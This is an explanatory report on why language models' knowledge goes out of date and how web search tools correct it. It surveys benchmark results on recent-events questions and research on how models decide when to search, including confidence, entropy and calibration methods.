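# Whether web search keeps AI models' answers current, and when models fail to search

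## How model knowledge goes out of date, and what a search tool does

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from an enormous collection of text that ends at some date. After that date, companies change chief executives, governments amend tax rates and software libraries rename their functions, but the model keeps giving the earlier facts as answers. Web search has become the usual remedy. The model outputs a search request, outside software runs the search, and the model answers from the results. In most products, though, a search runs only if the model requests it, and the model has only its old knowledge for judging when a search is worthwhile.

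A model's knowledge goes out of date because of how it is trained. A developer gathers web pages, books, code and other text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn any sequence of tokens into a probability for each possible next token. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next in the text gets a higher probability. If thousands of pages name the same woman as head of company X, her name ends up with a high probability after "the chief executive of company X is". The model doesn't store this fact as a database entry with a date. Further training teaches the model to converse, follow instructions and use tools. The developer then freezes the weights and releases the model, and every later conversation uses those same weights. If a user corrects the model, the correction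 changes only the text of that conversation.

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone, and a closed-book answer is one it gives without search or any other source. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. If a company was founded after the cutoff, the weights contain no name for its chief executive. A change of chief executive at an older company is worse, because the model is still as likely as before to give the old name. The result is a stale answer, one that was once correct and no longer is.

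Developers could retrain a model, but a full training run for a leading model is very expensive, and lighter training on new text alone tends to damage what the model learned before. So parametric knowledge advances in steps, when developers release a new model.

### The stated cutoff and the real one

Developers usually publish a single cutoff date per model. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) asked whether one date can be right for everything a model has learned. In their example, a layperson takes tax advice from a model that has an advertised cutoff of 2023 but has learned the 2022 version of the tax code best. They define a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version that most closely matches the model's knowledge of it, which in this example is 2022.

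They found it using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a lower perplexity means the text is more familiar to the model. The team collected monthly versions of 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured perplexity on the opening of each version, averaged the results by month, and looked for the month with the lowest average.

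The knowledge of models trained on the Pile, an open collection of training text, best matched the Wikipedia of around March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in the Pile. RedPajama, a later family of open models, was trained on data that included a complete Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but its knowledge best matched the Wikipedia of mid-2019, nearly four years earlier.

Cheng and colleagues could explain why because they were able to search the training data. Web crawls contain a lot of old material, and a crawl from 2023 includes copies of Wikipedia articles going back to 2016, many of them on other sites. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their filters missed copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers. In RedPajama, more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023, and they outnumbered the one fresh copy. The Pile did not have this problem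 because its makers deliberately included their Wikipedia copy three times. Using a bigger model did not help either, since within two model families the lowest point stayed in the same month at every size.

Articles from the *New York Times* showed no such mismatch. Perplexity began to rise in early 2020, just where the data ended. A newspaper adds new articles and mostly leaves the old ones alone, whereas an encyclopedia or a legal code keeps revising the same page, so old and new versions of that page can conflict. A question like "Who is the chief executive of company X?" likewise has old and new answers that can conflict.

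These were small open models by today's standards, and perplexity measures how well a model predicts a given wording, which is not quite the same as which fact it will state. Still, Google DeepMind's model card for a current model, *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, describes a similar spread. It lists a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that knowledge in some domains, which it does not specify, may stop at January 2025, fourteen months earlier.

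### How far behind the models of late 2026 are

Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a cutoff of June 2026 for all four models in its current lineup, including Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's cutoff as 30 April 2026. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in a third-party software directory, lists 18 May 2026 for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Where a developer names only a month, the table below counts the model's age from the end of that month.

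| Model | Stated cutoff | Age of the knowledge on 5 December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | 5 months | Anthropic |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 18 May 2026 | 6½ months | TrustList |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 7 months | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026; January 2025 in some domains | 8 months; 22 months | Google DeepMind |

The table leaves out Google's newest models because we have no cutoff dates for them. According to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon*, Google states no cutoff for that model, which it released on 18 November 2026.

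Part of the delay already exists when a model is released. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, six months after its cutoff. Google's *Gemini models* lists a January 2025 cutoff for Gemini 3 Pro, which came out about ten months later, in November 2025. Anthropic's recent gaps have been shorter. Its *Claude Fable 5* lists a January 2026 cutoff and a June release, and its *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a June cutoff and a release two months later, on 1 September.

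A model's knowledge continues to age while the model is in service. Anthropic has promised not to retire Fable 5.1 before September 2027, by which time its knowledge will be fourteen months old. Older models can stay in service much longer. In mid-2026, Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* still listed Claude Opus 3, whose training data ended in August 2023.

A lag of five or six months is short by the standards of a few years ago, but it is long enough for an election, a merger or several releases of a software package. Faster training will not eliminate it. A model is hardly more likely to name a chief executive who took over in the last weeks before the cutoff than one who took over after it, because its training data contains only a few weeks of articles about the new chief executive and years of articles about the old one.

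### One question through a tool call

Suppose company X replaced its chief executive in September 2026. In December, a user asks an assistant, "Who is the chief executive of company X?" The assistant runs on a model with a June cutoff.

The provider's software normally puts other text before the user's question, including today's date and a description of each available tool. The model processes all of this, along with the question, as text to continue. The description of a search tool gives its name, a sentence or two about what it does, and the format for a request, such as a field for the query.

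The model then produces tokens. It may write an answer, most likely with the old name. It may abstain, declining to give a definite answer. Or it may write a tool call, a structured request that names the search tool and contains a query such as "company X chief executive 2026". A tool call is only text, and the model has no internet connection of its own, so no search happens until software outside the model recognises the request and acts on it.

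If a developer built the tool, the developer's own application runs it. The application returns the result under the identifier of the original call, as OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* explains, so that the model can match results to requests. GPT-6 can keep reasoning or call other tools while it waits. If the tool is a provider's built-in web search, the provider's servers run it. In both cases the results, usually titles, addresses and passages of text, go into the model's input after the question and the call, and the model continues from there. Because the input now includes the September announcement, the new name becomes the probable continuation, and the user gets the right answer.

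The search does not change the model's weights. If another user asks the same question a minute later, the model again has only the old name unless it writes a new query.

A model chooses whether to search by predicting whether the next tokens begin an answer or a tool call. The weights behind that prediction date from before the change, so they can't reflect that company X has a new chief executive. At best, the model can draw on more general information, such as that chief executives change, that the date in the input is months past the cutoff, and that searching helped with similar questions in training. Without the date in the input, it has little basis for even that reasoning. A name that appeared thousands of times in the training data also makes an immediate answer more likely, although frequency in old text is no evidence that the person still has the job.

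An organisation's administrator can switch web search off, as Anthropic notes, and the model can then give only a closed-book answer.

### Kinds of retrieval

In the oldest arrangement, software searches for every question before the model runs and places the results in the input. The model can't fail to search, because it doesn't decide whether to. However, the software also searches when the user only wants a sentence translated or two numbers added, and the query is typically the user's own wording, even when that makes a poor query.

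Most current assistants leave the search to the model, as in the example above. In agentic search, the model searches over several rounds, reading the results and choosing the next query itself. For company X, it might first find a report that the chief executive is resigning, then search for the successor, then check the company's site to see whether the successor has started. Google sells such an agent, Gemini Deep Research, and says it plans and carries out research across hundreds of sources. More rounds give a model more chances to notice a change, but a person or system must still decide to run the first search.

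These arrangements appeared roughly in that order. In 2020, Patrick Lewis and colleagues at Facebook AI Research introduced retrieval-augmented generation, which connected a language model to a searchable copy of Wikipedia. In a test much like the question about company X, they asked who held 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018, and swapped the copy of Wikipedia without retraining the model. The system named about 70% of the leaders correctly with the copy from the matching year, and 12% or fewer with the wrong year's copy. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to write its own queries and follow links in a text-only browser, using human demonstrations and people's preferences between answers. Meta's Toolformer (2023) learned when to call a tool. The researchers had a model insert trial calls into ordinary text, kept those whose results made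 the following words easier to predict, and trained the model on the text with those calls included. Search reached the general public with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023, ChatGPT's search feature in October 2024 and Claude's in March 2025.

### Four outcomes, and two ways to be wrong

Once a model may choose, each question falls into one of four cells.

| | Search needed | Search not needed |
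|---|---|---|
| **Model searched** | Useful search: the results can correct or complete what the model remembers | Needless search: the results could not improve the answer |
| **Model did not search** | Missed search: the model answered from memory and should not have | Sound answer from memory |

A missed search is harder to notice than a needless one. A needless search costs some money and takes a few seconds, and the provider can see it on the bill. When a model fails to search, its answer looks like any other. The user gets a fluent reply with the wrong name in it, or a denial of real news, as when some assistants insisted in January 2026 that US forces had not captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

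Whether a search was needed can be judged by its result or by what anyone could have known beforehand. If company X had kept its chief executive, a search in December would have returned the name the model already had. That search would have been unnecessary by the first standard but sensible by the second. Anyone counting needless searches has to choose one of these standards, and the choice may change the count a good deal.

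### Calibration

Judging a model only by what it could have known requires a measure of how confident it was and how far that confidence can be trusted. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model is perfectly calibrated if P(correct | stated confidence = *p*) = *p* for every value of *p*. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 90 are right, it is well calibrated at that level; if only 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A model can be perfectly calibrated without being accurate, for example if it states 50% confidence in every answer and gets half of them right.

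A model's calibration can also go out of date. Suppose the 100 questions ask who runs 100 different companies, and at the cutoff the model answers 90 correctly, matching its stated confidence of 90%. If chief executives stay for seven years on average and leave at a steady rate, about 6% of the companies will have a new one within five months, and the model will be right on about 85 questions. After 22 months, the age of the oldest knowledge that Google DeepMind warns of, it will be right on about 69. The weights have not changed, so unless the model allows for the time that has passed, its stated confidence will still be 90%. If the rule is to search whenever confidence drops below 90%, the model will not search for any of the answers.

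## Measuring how much search improves answers about recent events

To measure what search adds, researchers ask a model the same questions twice, once closed-book (without search) and once with a search tool, and compare the share it answers correctly. Suppose 100 companies have changed chief executive since a model's training cutoff. If the model names 5 of the new chief executives closed-book and 80 with search, search has added 75 percentage points. This is a net figure, so search may have corrected 77 answers and spoiled 2, for instance by returning a page about another company with a similar name.

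The measured benefit of search depends heavily on the questions. If the model already knows most of the answers, even an excellent search tool will seem to add little. The test works best with questions about facts from after the model's training cutoff, because the model should get almost none of them right without search.

### Why old questions mislead

Many standard test questions are too old to measure how much search helps with recent events. FreshQA, which Vu and colleagues wrote to test models on changing facts, has 600 fixed questions whose correct answers change. In *LiveNewsBench*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) gave the latest version to leading models without internet access. Gemini 3 Pro still got 74.3% right and GPT-5.2 got 72.2%. Even on the 154 questions with the fastest-changing answers, both scored about 47%. On the team's own new questions, about events in November and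 December 2025, the same two models scored only 20.5% and 21.5%.

Many FreshQA answers change slowly or predictably, so a model with a recent cutoff has often seen the current answer in training. If Gemini 3 Pro scored, say, 90% on FreshQA with search, a tester could attribute only about 16 points to search and might conclude that search hardly matters.

Other popular tests have similar problems. Zhang and colleagues cite scores of 62.5% on SimpleQA and 82.9% on TriviaQA without search. Both tests are collections of short factual questions with fixed answers. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions that developers also use to test search, mostly measures reasoning and expert knowledge. GPT-5's score on it rises only from 24.8% to 30.7% when the model can search.

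### Building questions from the news

LiveNewsBench avoids this problem by generating its questions from recent news. It takes events from Wikipedia's current events archive, which summarises major stories from around the world. GPT-4.1 turns each summary into a search query, which retrieves articles from about 100 reputable outlets, published between three days before the event and eleven days after it. GPT-4.1 then discards unrelated articles, leaving an average of 5.3 per event.

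Next, GPT-5.1 Thinking reads the articles and writes a question with a short factual answer. The question must make sense to someone who hasn't seen the articles, and answering it must require information from more than one of them. GPT-5.1 then works out the answer again from the articles, and the software drops the question if the two answers don't match. In the last automatic step, GPT-5.1 checks the question against a reworded version of the rules.

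One of the researchers then reviewed questions about November and December 2025, accepting or rejecting each one without editing it, until 200 had passed. About 15% of the questions failed this review, though they had passed every automatic check. An outside researcher reviewed 100 questions, rejecting 19% and agreeing with the first reviewer on 92%.

The rules also exclude any question whose answer might change later. That makes grading easier, but it leaves out cases like company X, where the model has learned an old answer and may give it instead of the new one. LiveNewsBench mainly tests whether a model can find a fact it has never seen, which may be easier than replacing a fact it knows well.

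### What search added

Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same simple search program. At each step, the model could send search queries, open pages from the results, or give its answer. Each query returned ten results, each with the page's title, its address and a short extract. The model could make up to five searches and five page visits per question. GPT-4.1 then compared the final answer with the reference answer.

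The table shows selected results on the 200 human-checked questions. Two models also took the test with their own developer's search service.

| Model | Closed-book | With the researchers' search program | Gain in points | With the developer's search service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10.0% | 84.5% | 74.5 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 82.0% | 69.0 | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 74.0% | 52.5 | 90.0% |
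| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5% | 60.5% | 40.0 | – |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.5% | 49.5% | 46.0 | – |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 14.0% | 48.0% | 34.0 | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.0% | 27.0% | 17.0 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 11.0% | – | – |

Models scored 3.5% to 21.5% without search and 11% to 90% with it. With only 200 questions, a score near 80% has a margin of error of about five or six points, so the top two models in the table are effectively tied. The gains from search are much too large to be chance, though. Qwen3 8B, a small model that got almost no questions right from memory, answered half correctly with search, more than twice the best score without it.

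Knowing more did not make a model better at searching. GPT-5.2 scored highest without search but scored ten points below DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking when both used the same search program.

### Why the scores with search vary so much

Some models lost points because they wrote tool calls that the search program could not recognise. Kimi K2 Thinking got the format wrong in 44% of samples, compared with 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking. If all of Kimi's misformatted samples ended in wrong answers, it was right on about 86% of the rest, which would make it about as accurate as the top models.

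Models also scored lower when the researchers cut the limit from five searches to one. GPT-5.2 fell from 74% to 62.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 82% to 53.5%, as expected for questions that draw on several articles. DeepSeek V3.2 without its reasoning mode fell from 83% to 20%, but that drop exaggerates the value of extra searches because open models often ignored the one-search limit and produced output that the program could not use.

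Raising the limit from five searches to seven made little difference to most models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped 15 points and Gemini 3 Pro gained 14. Such large changes in opposite directions suggest that one run of the test measures a particular model's performance only roughly.

The developers' own search services had opposite effects on two models. GPT-5.2 rose from 74% with the researchers' program to 90% with OpenAI's service, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 82% to 40% with Anthropic's. The researchers did not control how many searches these services ran, and they could not see enough of how either one worked to explain the difference. It might come from the instructions, the search engine or how familiar the model was with the tool. Because a model can do well with one search tool and badly with another, a score measures the model and the tool together.

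### Right answers without a search

GPT-5.2 got 21.5% of the LiveNewsBench questions right closed-book, even though they are about events after the cutoff. Zhang and colleagues read through the correct closed-book answers and found that models sometimes reasoned their way to them from older knowledge. One question asked which US agency had struck a Venezuelan dock where smugglers allegedly loaded drugs onto boats. GPT-5.2 and many other leading models correctly answered the CIA. They had no report of the strike, but the CIA's long history of covert operations abroad made it a good guess.

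Guessing is much easier when a question lists possible answers. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote multiple-choice questions from each day's BBC reporting for two weeks in February 2026. On the questions about the United States and Canada, the chatbots scored 89–97% with search and still scored 51–61% without it. Grok 4 averaged 0.8 errors a day on 25 questions with search and 12.2 without it.

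The models scored 51–61% closed-book on events only hours old, probably because they knew enough about the people and places involved to rule out some of the five options. Blind guessing would give 20%. If a model knew the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guessed blindly on the rest, its expected score would be *k* + 0.2(1 − *k*). A score of 57%, roughly the average here, would then require *k* to be about 46%, but the models could not have known that much of that day's news.

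Suzgun and colleagues also removed the answer options from one day's questions. With search on, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 70%. They did not run the closed-book test without options, but the low LiveNewsBench scores suggest that closed-book accuracy would have fallen even more. If so, the multiple-choice test understates what search adds.

A lucky guess counts as correct in all these tests, even though the model had no evidence for it and would have misled the user if a different agency had struck the dock.

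### Newer models and ageing questions

Newer models have since replaced the ones in the table, and the questions have aged. Braintrust's *You.com vs built-in web search* (2026) shows both effects. In August 2026, Braintrust, which sells software for testing AI systems, used 1,329 LiveNewsBench questions about events from May to December 2025 to compare You.com's search service with OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Its page recommends You.com for recent events, so its ranking of the services calls for some caution, but bias is less of a concern in its comparison with no search.

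| Model | Closed-book | With You.com search | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 50.7% | 84.8% | 34.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.7% | 79.2% | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 8.1% | 80.7% | 72.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.8% | 79.2% | 76.4 |

GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model that OpenAI released in July 2026, answered half the LiveNewsBench questions correctly without search. A few months earlier, the best model had answered only about a fifth of the human-checked questions correctly without it. Like FreshQA, LiveNewsBench is becoming less useful for measuring how much search helps this model, because the model can answer many of the questions from memory.

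Without search, GPT-5.6 Terra correctly answered 64% of the questions about May 2025 but only 34% of those about December, presumably because its training data contained more articles about the older events. With You.com search, it scored 80% for May and 86% for December, so most of the change in the gain came from the drop in its score without search. Search added 53 points for events eight or nine months old and 18 points for events fourteen to sixteen months old. A reported gain from search is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how old the events were.

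The four models' scores were 48 points apart without search, but within six points of each other with it. On questions like these, a cheaper model with search can therefore come close to a more expensive one. The gap between search services had also narrowed. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 78.8% with Anthropic's own search and 79.2% with You.com, a difference that could easily be chance. The collapse that Zhang and colleagues saw with Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not recur. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 81.2% with OpenAI's search, about four points less than with You.com.

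Some of the reference answers are wrong, so it is hard to tell how much scores could still improve. For example, every version of the test produced the answer that the Forum for Democracy party gained four seats in the 2025 Dutch election, going from three to seven, but the dataset's answer is three. Human reviewers rejected about 15% of the questions they checked, but they did not check most of the 1,329 questions. If a similar share of the unchecked questions are faulty, scores in the low eighties may already be close to the highest possible.

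Some of the remaining errors are real, however. Accuracy with search was 88% on sports questions and 75% on questions about disasters and accidents. Unlike the final score of a match, a death toll can change for weeks, and old and new figures stay online together, so the model may find a figure that was correct when the article was published but has since been revised.

Models in Braintrust's test almost always searched when they could. Only 126 of 13,290 answers (less than 1%) came without a search, and 119 of those were from Claude Sonnet 5. The results show how much search helps when a model uses it, but they give little evidence of how often an assistant would skip a search in an ordinary conversation.

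### Questions with a new answer every day

Financial questions are closer to the problem of company X, because the question stays the same while the answer changes. *LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) pairs each question with a small program that fetches the current answer, such as the latest closing price of Beijing Automotive's shares, from a professional financial database. The program runs every day, so the reference answer stays current.

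The researchers tested six models in late 2026 with ordinary web search and page retrieval, but without access to the database. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 76.7%, Claude Opus 5 76.2% and GPT-6 Astra 74.5%. The lowest score was 70.9%. The researchers had excluded question types that every model answered correctly in an earlier trial, so these scores are probably lower than they would be on randomly selected financial questions.

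Wang and colleagues did not publish closed-book scores, but they tested how quickly correct answers go out of date. They took the reference answers from one day in September 2026 and graded them as if a model had given them the next day. Of the 109 answers, 66 had become wrong. When they repeated this a day later, 68 were wrong. A real model's memory is months old, but even a model that had perfectly memorised the previous day's answers would have scored about 40%.

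Even with search, the models got about a quarter of the questions wrong, rarely because they searched too little. They usually ran several searches and compared two or three pages, but the page they used often had a slightly different number from the one the question asked for. For the yield on two-year Chinese government bonds, some models took 1.247% from a website that collects figures from other sources, while the official value was 1.2439%. For a share that rarely trades, some reported the latest calendar day instead of the last day it traded.

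Longer answers give a model more chances to make this kind of mistake. *NewsBench* (2026) tested four leading models on 3,135 news prompts in the spring of 2026, with web search available. Forumai's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that 25% of Gemini's answers contained at least one false claim, as did 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's. The models were weak on finance here too, giving share prices that were off by a few dollars and market dates that were off by a day. The models were not also tested without search, so these figures don't show how many errors search prevented.

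### What developers report about everyday use

OpenAI has tried to measure errors in uses of chatbots that are more typical than difficult questions about last month's news. For GPT-5.2, which it released in December 2025, it used prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations and had another model, with web access, look for factual errors in the replies.

Published accounts of this test give two sets of figures. stephenvantran (2025), in *GPT‑5.2*, relays average error rates of 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, and adds that browsing lowers the rate for GPT-5.2. Aigazine reports that 5.8%, 8.8% and 7.3% of these models' responses, respectively, contained a major error. The lower figures are probably the ones with browsing, because they put GPT-5.2's rate about a third below GPT-5.1's, close to the 30% reduction OpenAI announced for a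 test with search switched on. In the higher figures, GPT-5.2's rate is only 14% below GPT-5.1's.

If that reading is right and both sets count the same kind of error, browsing cut GPT-5.2's error rate by nearly half and GPT-5's by more than half. GPT-5.2 improved by only about five percentage points, a tenth of its gain on LiveNewsBench. The smaller gain would make sense if most everyday questions do not depend on recent events.

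Error rates vary by model even when browsing is on. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports major errors in 4.8% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses, compared with 22.0% for the older o3 model and 20.6% for GPT-4o. Aigazine gives 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking, so comparing error rates from different reports is risky.

OpenAI's more recent reports, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), test factual accuracy on conversations in which users had flagged an error by an earlier model. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model. But the cards do not separate answers given with browsing from those given without it, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from better search.

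OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a task that would normally need a search, with the search tool unavailable, and checked whether the final reply mentioned the problem. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Users who know that no search took place can look up the answer elsewhere.

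## Recognising a question whose answer may have changed

Most of the questions in these tests were about recent news, so a model that searched every time would seldom search unnecessarily. Ordinary conversations also include many questions that need no search. The model, or a filter that runs before it, has to use indirect signs to decide when to search, because neither can find out whether company X has a new chief executive without searching.

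### Signs that a search may be needed

The wording of a question is the easiest sign to use. A few lines of code can start a search whenever "current", "latest" or "today" appears. But people often leave these words out, as in "Who is the chief executive of company X?", even when they plainly want the present one. A question in the past tense may also have an answer that has changed. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025), a test of how two commercial models use web search, includes a question about who was Rwanda's environment minister before Bernadette Arakwiye, and dates the answer to August 2025. A word filter also causes needless searches, for instance when a physics student asks for the current through a resistor.

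The kind of fact a question asks for helps show whether its answer may have changed. Office-holders, prices and software versions change, while birthplaces and boiling points do not. However, a question about a fixed fact can depend on one that changes. "Where was the chief executive of company X born?" asks for a birthplace, but the answer can change whenever the company appoints someone else.

An unfamiliar name may belong to a product or person that appeared after the training data ended. It may also belong to an obscure eighteenth-century painter, in which case a search is still useful, though nothing has changed. When the facts about something familiar change, the model has no unfamiliar name to notice. For example, it has seen company X's name thousands of times, and that name stays the same when the chief executive leaves.

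The more time has passed since a model's training cutoff, the more facts may have changed, so a gap of two years justifies more searching than a gap of two months. But the gap is the same for every question a user asks that day, so it can't distinguish a question about a company's chief executive, whose answer may have changed, from one about the boiling point of water. The gap is also uncertain, because a model's knowledge of a source can be years older than the stated cutoff, as Cheng and colleagues found with Wikipedia.

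The remaining sign is the model's own confidence, which researchers have studied far more than the others.

### Deciding to search when confidence is low

Mallen and colleagues (2023), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used the popularity of a question's subject as a substitute for the model's confidence. They measured popularity by counting views of the subject's Wikipedia page, which requires no access to the model. Models did well on popular subjects and badly on rare ones, so the researchers searched only when a subject's popularity fell below a threshold. They set a separate threshold for each type of fact, such as a person's occupation or a film's director, using questions with known answers.

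Searching only when a subject's page gets few views works for facts that a model never learned properly. It can fail badly for facts that change, such as who holds an office. Presidents and the heads of famous companies have some of the most viewed pages, so the model would answer questions about them from memory.

Other methods use the probabilities the model gives to its tokens. FLARE, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2023, has the model draft its next sentence. If the probability of any token in the draft falls below a threshold, the software runs a search and the model rewrites the sentence with the results in its input. Suppose the draft says that a bridge opened in 1932, and the model gave "1932" a probability of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.4, FLARE would search before the date reached the user.

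Entropy, a common alternative to looking at single tokens, measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. It is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over all of them. The entropy is about 0.13 if the model gives one name a probability of 0.97 and another 0.03, and about 1.39 if it gives four names 0.25 each. Software can take the average or highest entropy across an answer and search if it is too high. It can also sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they disagree.

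Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025) compared 35 of these methods in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*. Eight were complete search systems such as FLARE, and 27 were simpler estimates of uncertainty. All used the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 500 questions from each of six standard collections. The table shows the share of correct answers on three of these collections, with the average number of searches per question in brackets.

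| Rule | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 44.6% (0) | 63.6% (0) | 28.6% (0) |
| Always search once | 49.6% (1) | 61.0% (1) | 41.0% (1) |
| FLARE | 45.0% (2.07) | 64.8% (1.39) | 37.2% (4.07) |
| Best uncertainty estimate | 51.2% (0.81) | 66.2% (0.28) | 41.4% (0.99) |

On TriviaQA, always searching scored slightly lower than never searching. Using the best uncertainty estimate to decide when to search gave the highest score and skipped 72% of the searches. With 500 questions, differences of two or three points could be chance, and the researchers picked the best estimate for each dataset after seeing the scores. The reduction in searches is too large to be chance, but it almost disappeared on HotpotQA, where questions require several facts and the method searched 99% of the time.

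FLARE searched more often than the simple estimates and was less accurate than the best of them on all three collections. Some of the other complex systems did better on questions that needed several facts, but mostly for reasons other than choosing well when to search. Their scores for whether the model knew an answer had almost no correlation with whether it did. An ideal rule that searched exactly when a search was needed would have been more accurate and more efficient than every method.

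Methods that inspect an answer can only be used once the model has written at least part of it. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) tried to measure confidence beforehand. They gave the model a question, asked whether it could answer accurately, and measured the probability of "yes" before it wrote anything. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the researchers calculated this probability at every layer and at several positions in the text. They then averaged the results, giving the most weight to the last layer and the last token. Unlike methods that train a separate predictor on the model's internal activity, this one needs no training.

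The method's score is how often it gave higher confidence to a question the model could answer than to one the model couldn't, with one of each picked at random. Guessing would score 50%. The method averaged 67% with the largest model tested, Qwen 14B, and reached 72% on TriviaQA. On mathematics problems it took 0.3 seconds per question and scored 66.8%, while eight methods that first generate an answer took 10 to 181 seconds and scored 56.7% to 68.5%. The early estimate is therefore much faster than the other methods and about as good, but all of them make many mistakes. It also requires access to the model's internal calculations, which the companies behind the leading closed models don't give outsiders.

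Neither comparison tests for stale answers, and both may reward them. Both use question collections with fixed reference answers, some of which are out of date. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) examined the six collections that Moskvoretskii and colleagues used and found that about 10% of the questions on average, and 18% in Natural Questions, had answers that change. TriviaQA's reference answer for the Attorney General for England and Wales is Dominic Grieve, who had left the post long before 2025, when Richard Hermer held it. A model that answers "Dominic Grieve" from memory is marked correct, and the method that advised against a search gets credit. If the model had searched and answered "Richard Hermer", it would have been marked wrong.

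### Confidence and search in commercial models

The static part of *Look It Up* tests whether stated confidence could guide search in commercial models. In November 2025, Kale gave GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 783 questions about fixed facts from before May 2024, the earlier of the two models' cutoffs. One asked who was president of India's Constituent Assembly between June 1947 and December 1948. Each model answered every question twice, once without search and once with up to two searches allowed, and stated its confidence from 0 to 1 each time. With search, reported accuracy rose from 52.3% to 84.6% for GPT-5-mini and from 41.4% to 74.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

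Kale then simulated confidence-gated search, in which the system searches only if the closed-book confidence is below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0 to 1 moves the system gradually from never searching to always searching. At each setting, Kale compared the result with searching on randomly chosen questions, never searching, always searching, and an ideal rule that searched only when the search would lead to a correct answer.

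Searching only when confidence was low consistently beat choosing at random when to search, so low confidence helped identify questions on which a search was likely to help. Accuracy peaked well before models searched on every question. Searches can also introduce errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched on 607 questions and changed a right answer to a wrong one on 26 of them. The ideal rule still did clearly better than the confidence rule, because some confident answers were wrong and some searches on uncertain questions found nothing useful.

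The stated confidence became less reliable once search was on. Kale measured this with expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. The error rose from 0.10 to 0.27 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.14 to 0.26 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Kale attributes the increase to overconfidence, whether or not the search had settled the question. If so, a system can use closed-book confidence to decide whether to search at first, but should not use the confidence stated after searching to decide whether to search again.

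These results need some caution because the GPT-5-mini figures are inconsistent. Kale reports that the model searched on 681 of the 783 questions and answered 505 of those correctly. Even if it had answered all of the other 102 correctly, its overall accuracy would have been 77.5%, below the reported 84.6%. The closed-book figures have the same problem. The model answered 243 of the same 681 questions correctly, so its overall closed-book accuracy could have been at most 44.1%, but the reported figure is 52.3%.

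The calibration error of 0.27 is also hard to reconcile with the reported accuracy of 84.6%. A model with that accuracy can be overconfident by at most 15.4 percentage points on average, even if it states full confidence in every answer. Either the error includes a good deal of underconfidence, or one of the two numbers is wrong.

Claude Haiku 4.5's counts are consistent with its accuracies, but they suggest that search did not produce the whole gain. On the 176 questions where it did not search, it got about 80 right in the closed-book run and about 121 when search was available. Those 41 extra correct answers account for about five of the 33 points it gained. The difference may arise because the two runs used different instructions and answer formats, and Kale graded by exact text match. The instructions for stating confidence also differed, which may explain some of the change in calibration.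 The finding that gating beats random choice depends less on exact numbers, though it also compares answers from these two runs.

### How often models guess

A rule based on confidence works only if the model shows some doubt when it does not know an answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult questions about business, law, health, science and other fields. The test is closed-book (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). Models are instructed to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

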